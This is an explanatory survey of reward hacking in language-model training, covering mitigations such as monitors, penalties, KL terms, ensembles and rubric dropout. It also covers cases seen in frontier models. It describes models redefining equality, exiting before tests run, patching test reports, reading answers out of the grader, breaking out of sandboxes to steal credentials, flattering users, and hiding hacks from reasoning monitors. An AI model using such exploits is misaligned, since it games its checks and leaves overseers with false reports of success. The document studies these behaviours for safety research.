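With 10% of the labels flipped, c is 0.9 and f is 0.1. On a puzzle that the model solves 35% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2.4, so Wong's penalty of 3.0 is enough. On a puzzle that the model never solves, the penalty has to exceed 3.75, so hacking still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. This may be why one of the three penalty runs with this monitor ended in heavy hacking, while the average over all three was 15%.

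### More seeds and longer runs

Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda then repeated the comparison with ten seeds and 400 steps in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The remedies did worse this time, and even screening with the true labels failed in four of the ten runs.

The true labels count a response as a hack only if it replaces the tests and its solution is wrong. A response with a correct solution and a fake test stays in the batch and earns the full reward, so the model keeps learning to write fake tests. Later it writes them with wrong solutions too. Hacking was already rising slowly in the three earlier runs when they stopped at step 200, which suggests that screening had only delayed it.

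Penalties from realistic monitors failed in most of the longer runs, although the earlier probe had prevented hacking in all three of its runs. The earlier probe was trained on hacks of this kind of coding test, while the later one was trained on general examples of deception and caught only 51% of hacks in a check on coding answers. When Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a probe on hacks from three unprotected runs, it again suppressed hacking, both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. However, those runs used easier puzzles, which reduce hacking by themselves.

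For each monitor, the formula uses the monitor's error rates before training to give the smallest penalty that would remove the incentive to hack. The standard runs used a penalty of 3.0.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Penalty needed, unsolvable puzzle | Penalty needed, 35% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 10% flipped | 90% | 10% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| True labels, 30% flipped | 70% | 30% | 7.5 | 4.9 |
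| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Same probe, flagging less | 13% | 0.8% | 25 | 16 |

The last row fits the experiments, in which penalties from monitors that flagged few hacks did not reduce hacking. The calculation also predicts that the Qwen judge would do better than labels with 30% flipped, but the flipped labels did at least as well. The formula assumes that a monitor's error rates stay constant during training, but penalising detected hacking can teach a model to hide it. A model can't learn to exploit the errors in the flipped labels because they are random.

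Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work. Raychev and colleagues found the same for judges that supply the reward itself. GLM 5.1, a more capable judge than Qwen3 235B, was slightly less accurate before training (85.2% compared with 85.7%), but the runs that used it had less hacking.

Easier puzzles reduced reward hacking without any monitor. When the model could solve 49% of the training puzzles at the start instead of 20%, it hacked in six of ten runs instead of all ten, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The researchers extended these runs to 800 steps and found almost the same hacking rates as at step 400, so the easier puzzles seem to have prevented hacking in some runs, not just delayed it. Giving partial credit for each test passed, which should also narrow the gap between hacks and honest attempts, didn't significantly delay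 hacking.

### Asking for the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompt but not the reward or the update rule. The developer adds an instruction to use the hack, or a statement that the hack is acceptable, and removes it before using the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack when asked rather than by default.

This method isn't meant to delay reward hacking and may well make it start earlier, since Wong looked for instructions that made the untrained model hack more often. One told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, another described the task as a search for flaws in the training environment, and a third explained the loophole outright. As intended, the model hacked during training in all but one of the runs.

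After Wong removed the instruction, some models hacked rarely and others almost as much as if they had been trained without it. Combining the instruction to pass the tests with the explanation of the loophole gave the best protection, but it also reduced coding performance the most. It is also less useful in practice, because a developer who can describe the loophole can usually close it.

According to *Steering RL Training*, earlier work had successfully used inoculation prompting in supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 2 7B, though its results also varied a lot between prompts. Researchers at Anthropic used the method in reinforcement learning of a larger model and found that it kept reward hacking from spreading into other kinds of misbehaviour. They didn't measure whether the model still hacked without the instruction. The method may therefore be more useful for limiting the side effects of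 hacking than for reducing hacking itself.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives stable training, fluent text and less reward hacking as the usual reasons for using a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/w), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

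In Wong's set-up, a hack earns 3 points more than a wrong answer, so training multiplies the odds of a hack over a wrong answer by e^(3/w), where w is the penalty weight. If hacks start at 0.09% of answers to an unsolvable puzzle, they would grow to half at w = 0.43 but stay below 2% at w = 1. However, a correct solution earns the same 3 points, so the penalty limits equally rare correct solutions just as much.

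Wong, Engels and Nanda used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 in all their runs. This is probably far too small to prevent hacking, though it isn't strictly comparable with the weights in the calculation because GRPO rescales rewards.

Recent tests of stronger KL penalties had conflicting results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight and without the penalty, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used a loophole like Wong's and found that a stronger KL penalty did suppress hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model, so the penalty also prevented most of the useful learning. The paper's own training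 method, PPR, suppressed hacking and kept the gain in accuracy.

The calculation can reconcile these findings, since a weak penalty allows both hacking and learning while a strong one limits both. But the experiments also differ in their tasks and graders, so the penalty's weight may not be the whole explanation.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where the KL penalty does harm. When hacks and correct solutions earn the same reward, the penalty pulls their ratio back towards what it was in the starting model. That helps if training would otherwise make hacks more common. In one of the paper's settings, training was making hacks rarer, and raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 stopped that decline and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

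With early stopping, the developer leaves the training step unchanged but ends the run before hacking takes over, giving up any honest progress that would have come later. In Wong's set-up, that means stopping before about step 80. The developer also has to recognise when to stop, which is hard when an exploit stays rare for most of the run and then spreads quickly.

A more selective approach is to restrict the direction of the updates instead of their total size. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of the weight changes shifts much more in runs with reward hacking than in runs without it. So they kept each gradient within a set of directions taken from training without hacking. On mathematical problems, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's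 performance.

### Combining graders and changing the criteria

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several and combines their scores, for example by averaging them, so an answer that exploits a flaw in one model gains less. In the two best-known studies, both from 2024, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

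The formula for selection on a noisy score suggests why the benefit is limited. If true quality and a single reward model's error both have a variance of 1, half of any proxy gain is real. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the real share to 83%. If all five models share half of the error variance, averaging only cuts it to 0.6, and the real share is 63%. No number of such models could raise it above 67%. Models with the same training data or base model probably share many of their errors.

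Ensembles also require developers to train and run additional reward models. Later work tried averaging the weights of several reward models into one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs less compute, for rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks. At each training step, they randomly left out about 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 rollouts for a prompt were scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remained comparable.

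Randomly omitting criteria doesn't change which answers have the advantage on average before GRPO rescales the rewards, but it makes the reward less reliable for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer is a full point above its group on one criterion, and another is 0.1 points above on each of ten. If each criterion is independently omitted with 50% probability, both answers keep an average lead of 0.5 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

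The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to separate sets of questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Criteria left out | Highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
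| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Scientific | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Scientific | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Scientific | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Rubric dropout made the decline smaller but didn't postpone it. All three runs on scientific questions peaked near step 200. By step 600 the score had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points, about three-quarters as much, with half of the criteria left out. The advantage of dropout persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to two full passes through the training data.

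Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The scientific run without dropout scored 67.5 at its best, well above the later average of any run with dropout. But finding that peak required the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout is mainly useful to a developer who can't afford frequent checks and is likely to train for too long.

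Dropping criteria didn't always help. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on medical questions when about half of the criteria were dropped, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 60% dropped than with none. Each condition had only one run. Late in the scientific run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, so part of the fall in that run's score may come from answers being cut off.

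Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a shortcut can keep earning reward from one copy when another is omitted. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has an independent 50% chance of omission, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a whole, which further raised the scores the stronger judge gave at every model size.

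### Repairing the loophole

When a developer knows about a loophole, closing it is usually the simplest remedy. Wu and Tang instead lower the advantage of suspicious rollouts, but they accept that restricting a model's access to the tests would generally be easier. After a loophole is closed, however, training may reinforce another exploit.

*Kevin* (2025) describes successive reward hacks in a project that trained models to write CUDA kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Early versions based on a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation or called it from their own code. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could solve more of the tasks. It still took a shortcut by rewriting only the easy operations and leaving the ones worth speeding up in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The developers then gave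 zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

A natural way to measure a repair is to count the training steps before another exploit takes over. Under the simple growth model, this count should depend partly on when the repair happens. Suppose one exploit starts at 0.1% of rollouts and another at 0.01%, both work on every puzzle, and both earn the same reward. The ratio between them stays the same as they grow, so when the first reaches half of the rollouts, the second is already at 5%.

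With the natural gradient, if the developer closes the first loophole at that point and continues from the same weights, the second exploit takes 2.9 units of time to reach half of the rollouts. It takes 6.9 units if the developer closes the loophole when the first exploit is at 1%, and 9.2 if training restarts from the original weights. A late repair therefore lasts much longer if the developer also goes back to an earlier version of the model. These figures assume that the exploits don't share skills, so a general tendency to look for flaws would shorten all these times.

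Repairs can also continue throughout training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) present one such system, Dynalize, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. A language model periodically reads recent rollouts, looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for it. A judge then applies the penalties to every rollout.

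In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. Dynalize allowed longer training and produced better final results. Its advantage remained even after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found. This suggests that frequent repair can keep training useful for longer, though it relies on another model detecting each behaviour and a judge recognising it.

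### The cost in task performance

A perfect monitor needn't reduce performance. In Wong's first experiment, models trained with the true labels solved more puzzles than models trained without the loophole, whether the labels were used for penalties or for screening. This surprised Wong, who suggests that some behaviour similar to hacking may also hold back ordinary training.

More accurate monitors were associated with better final coding performance, with a correlation of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. A false alarm under screening only wastes a rollout, but under a penalty it discourages whatever the honest solution did. Penalties suppress hacking better, but with equally accurate monitors they left performance about 2.3 percentage points lower than screening did.

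In the longer experiment, models trained with Qwen3 235B as the judge solved 12.7% of the test puzzles, only slightly more than before training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4%. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more but could outweigh the reward for solving puzzles. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

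Wong, Engels and Nanda also tested improved monitors on two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and the training examples easier. They also used a stronger judge and switched the probes from penalties to screening. In the medical chat task, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance. The improved probe lowered it by 22.4 points but reduced performance by 1.2 points.

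The other task was to write short biographies, with a reward that gave double weight to the number of facts. Unprotected models learned to invent facts, and a fact-checking model could confirm only 11% of their claims. The improved judge suppressed the hacking and raised that share to 32%, compared with 23% before training. Models trained with equal weights, which removed the incentive to pad, reached 49%.

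## What has been observed in frontier models, in training and within single tasks

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, train on far more tasks than the small models in these experiments, and the loopholes in their tasks are mostly accidental. Developers have described some of the problems that arose in training, and outside testers have observed finished models looking for ways to raise a score within a single task.

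### Hacking in production training environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in coding environments from the company's production training. The model could hack the tests in three ways: redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded, exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or changing the test report so that failures appeared as passes.

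The researchers described these hacks to the model, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents they first trained it on, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The experiment therefore shows only what happens once a frontier model has been given a loophole, not how long it would take to discover one.

Learning to hack also led the model to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research far more often, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

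Outsiders don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Models earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for correct formatting.

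When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack in most runs. When the models instead learned about the hacks only from training on about 70,000 documents, they named the hacks in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0% to 7%. They used the hacks in coding tasks extremely rarely, whereas the original models never did. Reinforcement learning then made the hacking consistent in both Olmo models, with two random seeds each, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack.

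The Olmo result fits the simple growth model, in which training can amplify a rare exploit but not an absent one. To get it, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups of rollouts and let each update raise the probability of rare outputs by more. Larger groups also led to an earlier onset in SimHack.

Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions about hacking. The model learned to hack with all of them, soonest when the prompt asked for hacks and latest when the prompt forbade them. In some long runs the reward later collapsed to almost zero, and then the model learned to hack again, more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this. Like the retreat and rebound that Wu and Tang saw, this pattern means that the step at which hacking first appears can be a poor summary of a run.

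Other misbehaviour followed hacking less reliably than in Anthropic's experiment. The largest increase was in a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Olmo 7B did so in 65% of cases with one seed and 39% with the other, and Olmo 32B in 25% and 15%. On most other tests the rates stayed low. The documents alone made two of the four models misbehave more, before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't account for all of the misbehaviour in those two. Anthropic had not found this effect with its model.

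In two comparisons, a KL penalty also made the hacking less visible in the model's written reasoning. Without the penalty, the model usually mentioned the hack. With a penalty weight of 0.02, it more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then submitted a hack. Monitoring that relies on the reasoning could therefore place the start of hacking much too late. Golechha and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they haven't repeated the comparisons with more seeds.

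### New loopholes and slow repairs

These experiments used a fixed set of tasks, but a company keeps adding new ones while it trains. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's quality control fell behind. Anthropic began building monitoring tools with Claude Sonnet 3.7, after noticing only late in training that the model tended to hack. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, but a person still had to judge each one flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

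Such a system can deteriorate quickly. In a steady state, the number of flawed environments in use equals the number that enter each week times the average number of weeks before someone fixes or removes them. As a hypothetical example, if five enter each week and stay for an average of two weeks, ten are in use. If production doubles and the longer queue doubles the delay, the number rises to forty. If reviewers never catch up, it keeps growing.

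In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share that rewarded hacking was probably smaller. But some flawed environments went undetected, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

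In February, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. The episode gives a rough idea of how fast a frontier model can pick up unwanted behaviour.

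The behaviour had therefore developed and become noticeable within about three days. Anthropic doesn't give the number of steps, so this period can't be compared with the 80 to 100 steps in Wong's experiment. Going back should also make the repair last longer, as in the simple growth model.

Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an attempt to find out what the company's quality control prevents. Anthropic trained a model the size of its large Opus models on 80 production environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It never made such attacks before this training. In tests without a clear grader it still appeared well behaved, so ordinary safety tests would have revealed little.

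The earlier checkpoint is only a partial control, because the final model was trained both for longer and in flawed environments. A run of equal length on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two effects. None of the released Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, though those models differ in many other ways.

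### User approval as a reward

A model can raise a reward based on users' approval by flattering them. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in that update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company gave no results from a version trained without the ratings.

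OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The model did well on the company's other automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used, so the trial couldn't check the reward independently. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

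By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The four days from the start of the release to the rollback measure how quickly the company noticed and reacted. The model had already learned to flatter users during training, and OpenAI doesn't say how long that took.

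Ratings also arrive much sooner than the consequences of an answer. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users can approve of bad advice within seconds and regret it weeks later, but a reward based on their ratings includes only the approval.

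A harmless habit took far longer to attract attention. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures increasingly often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit didn't show up as a falling test score or a sudden change in a training metric. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that an investigation first linked the habit to its cause after GPT-5.4, when the mentions had risen even more.

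One reward signal had scored answers with these words higher than otherwise similar answers. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the mentions were especially common when users chose a "Nerdy" personality, but they spread to other answers. Rogero adds that OpenAI used such outputs to fine-tune later models, which reinforced the habit. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a rewarded word usually appeared in half of the texts within dozens of steps. At OpenAI, the habit took several model releases to spread, probably because the reward was strongest for one personality and the habit reached other answers partly through reused outputs.

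### Adaptation within one task

Within a task, a model can learn from the text in its context, including its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In 2024 Pan and colleagues called reward hacking that develops this way *in-context reward hacking*. In one of their examples, a model repeatedly revises social media posts to get more engagement, and the posts also become more toxic.

Some data from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, help to separate adaptation within a single task from cheating learned in training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) deals mainly with OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the running scorer for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled part of the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. o3 never receives METR's scores as rewards, so METR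 regards such behaviour as evidence of what o3 learned in training.

METR counted the runs with reward hacking in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks.

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: speeding up a training script | 21 | 21 |
| RE-Bench: building a solver for contest problems | 28 | 12 |
| RE-Bench: optimising a kernel | 24 | 6 |
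| All RE-Bench | 128 | 39 |
| All HCAST | 1,087 | 8 |

The rate was about 40 times as high on RE-Bench as on HCAST. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks, which makes the function easier to exploit and may prompt the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them.

On the task where o3 hacked in all 21 runs, METR separately checked the model's first output in 20 attempts and found a plan to hack in 16. Most of the hacking on this task therefore began before o3 had received any feedback, so the fast part of the adaptation must have happened in training. The comparison isn't exact, because the full runs used an earlier version of o3.

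Instructions did little to change the model's first plan. It planned to hack in 16 of 20 attempts when told not to cheat, in 19 when told to use only the intended methods, and in 14 when told that the results would help research on Alzheimer's disease. With so few attempts, these differences may be chance. The model doesn't seem to have misunderstood what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to copy the scorer's answer matched the user's intention, it answered no in ten out of ten trials.

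Some newer models did adapt to obstacles as they worked. Rogero describes Claude Opus 4.6 taking a web-search test called BrowseComp. The model sometimes inferred which benchmark its question came from, looked for the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them. Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failures. The failures matter for measuring speed because counting only successes would miss most of the searching. METR found that the same model tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks.

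Cheating has become common enough to spoil measurements of ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were over 100 tasks, from a few minutes to a day long. R&D World gives three estimates of the time horizon, which differ only in how METR treated the cheating.

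| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

Counting a cheat as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success mixes skill at the task with skill at exploiting the scorer, and makes the estimate at least 24 times as high. Discarding the cheats removed the data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level, so the interval is very wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. A better estimate would need new runs with the loopholes closed.

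Some of Sol's methods depended on learning about the scorer during the task. According to Rogero, in one task the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both resemble the adaptive attack on a leaderboard, but each took place within a single task.

Agents can also escalate when easier ways of cheating fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the test, according to Rogero.

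### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Most reports of cheating involve different models on different tasks, so their rates aren't comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same tasks in data processing, log analysis, software optimisation and file reconstruction. It recorded every command and file access, and used fixed rules to identify exploits whether or not the final answer was correct.

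In one task, the model had to find certain entries in a large log. The intended method took about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the files, found a folder with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. The prompt hadn't mentioned the folder or any grading.

Each task also had a hard version with the same loopholes, but it took more work to solve honestly. A successful honest run typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table shows the share of runs that included an exploit, for nine of the models.

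| Model | Standard tasks | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the hard versions more often, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are not individually significant. In the training experiments, hard problems made hacking spread sooner because honest attempts earned little reward. Thaman's results suggest that difficulty has a similar effect on models that have finished training.

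The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training but differ in later training. V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman takes the gap between them as strong evidence of a link between heavy reinforcement learning and hacking, but calls the comparison observational because all of the later training differs. The comparison can't show whether the worked examples made V3 less likely to hack or reinforcement learning made R1-Zero more likely to.

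Each model appears to have had about 275 scored runs, judging by both Thaman's description of the sample and the reported confidence intervals. V3's overall rate then amounts to about two exploits, compared with about 38 for R1-Zero. But Thaman reports a V3 rate of 0.4% to 0.8% in each of the four groups of tasks, and two exploits can't appear in four groups. Those rates therefore can't come from simple counts, and the agreement between the groups adds less support than Thaman claims. The overall gap is still large enough that sizeable errors wouldn't eliminate it.

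Exploits also became more common when a model had to complete several steps in a row, and rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step is the first with a hidden check, so the model can't confirm that its work will pass. Thaman thinks this uncertainty makes models more likely to take shortcuts. But longer tasks also involve more work and more chances for error, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

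Closing the loopholes, through measures such as restricting access to files and protecting the grading code, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models evidently didn't need the exploits for most of these tasks, so the hacking would have been hard to detect from their scores alone.

### Do hacking rates fall from one model to the next?

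Developers publish the results of safety tests on new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 already included tests of reward hacking. If a later card reports a lower rate of reward hacking, the developer may have reduced the general tendency to hack, or training may have covered the particular hacks in the test, in which case the hacking rate has itself become a target.

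Tests by outsiders show no steady fall in hacking across the industry. In Thaman's benchmark, the hacking rate fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 8.2% to 1.8% on the hard versions. The benchmark came out after both models, so Anthropic can't have fitted them to it, and the fall looks like a real improvement on tasks of this kind. But the newer Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on the early MirrorCode tasks. The two tests are too different to show that hacking rose, but a rate near zero on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

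For OpenAI's reasoning models, by contrast, the rate rose in Thaman's results, from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol came a year after its report on o3. Rogero found conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more. A report by the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found that they generally do, but with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models.

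Anthropic has encountered the problem of fitting to the test. After Claude 4, it didn't know at first which training changes would help with more than the specific failures it had caught. In 2026 it investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release checks hadn't indicated behaviour this serious, and Anthropic has since added tests specifically for it.

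In a simulation based on the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A separate test, which Anthropic kept out of training, is more informative about general improvement. It measured *biased reasoning*, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. The rate generally fell across successive models, and adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it further. However, biased reasoning is related to reward hacking but not the same thing, and the test will lose some of its value if Anthropic starts using it to choose models.

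A rate can also be low because the model recognises that it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues added various sentences to the prompt of an Olmo model that had learned to hack. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. They tested only two models, and the differences were small.

A change in how testers look for hacks can also create an apparent trend. METR compared two methods on the same runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A monitoring model found four hacks, and a search for suspiciously high scores found three, including two that the monitor had also found. Switching from the monitor to the score search would have made the rate appear to fall by a quarter. Penalizing hacks can also teach a model to hide them, so METR wouldn't take the disappearance of obvious hacks as proof that the problem was gone.

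### Training curves, disclosure and control runs

Developers rarely publish the hacking rate at each step of a production run, which would be the most direct evidence of how fast models adapt. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba published something close in its 2026 report on Qwen3-Coder-Next. Rogero reproduces a graph from the report that plots scores on a software benchmark against training steps, with and without a block on one kind of hack. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

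OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI models, tested o3 in situations where what the user asked for conflicted with what the grader preferred. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. This result doesn't measure how often o3 engaged in reward hacking.

Developers also decide what outsiders learn. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the company had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. Anthropic published its account of the flawed environments after its models had broken into real systems, and argues that its earlier investment probably prevented worse outcomes. Companies have reasons to describe problems that they believe they have fixed, though this doesn't make the findings false. The published cases also include only behaviour that someone noticed, so they probably overrepresent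 exploits that were easy to notice or spread quickly.

None of these company accounts compares a production run with an otherwise identical run whose loopholes were closed. Golechha and colleagues made that comparison with their open models by repeating the training with the hacks disabled. Olmo 7B still became slightly more misaligned, a change they would have attributed to reward hacking without the control run.

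## What benchmark and leaderboard records show about developers

Developers publish benchmark scores much more readily than training curves, and independent trackers record when each score appeared. A score can rise because a developer trained a better model, added data that resembles the test, improved the software around the model, or tried many versions and reported the best. The public record shows how fast scores rise from all these causes combined. Fresh questions and audits of individual tasks help separate the causes.

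### How soon a benchmark stops separating models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models, ranging in age from one month to nine and a half years. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. Their saturation index compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-placed models with the uncertainty in that gap.

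One of their examples is Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. For a score s on n questions, Akhtar and colleagues estimate the squared standard error as s(1 − s)/√n, which is 0.00035 for o3 and 0.00079 for Claude. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum, or 3.4 percentage points. The actual gap of 1 point is therefore R = 0.296 standard errors, and the index is

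S = exp(−R²) = exp(−0.296²) = 0.92

An index of 1 means that the first and fifth models are tied. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

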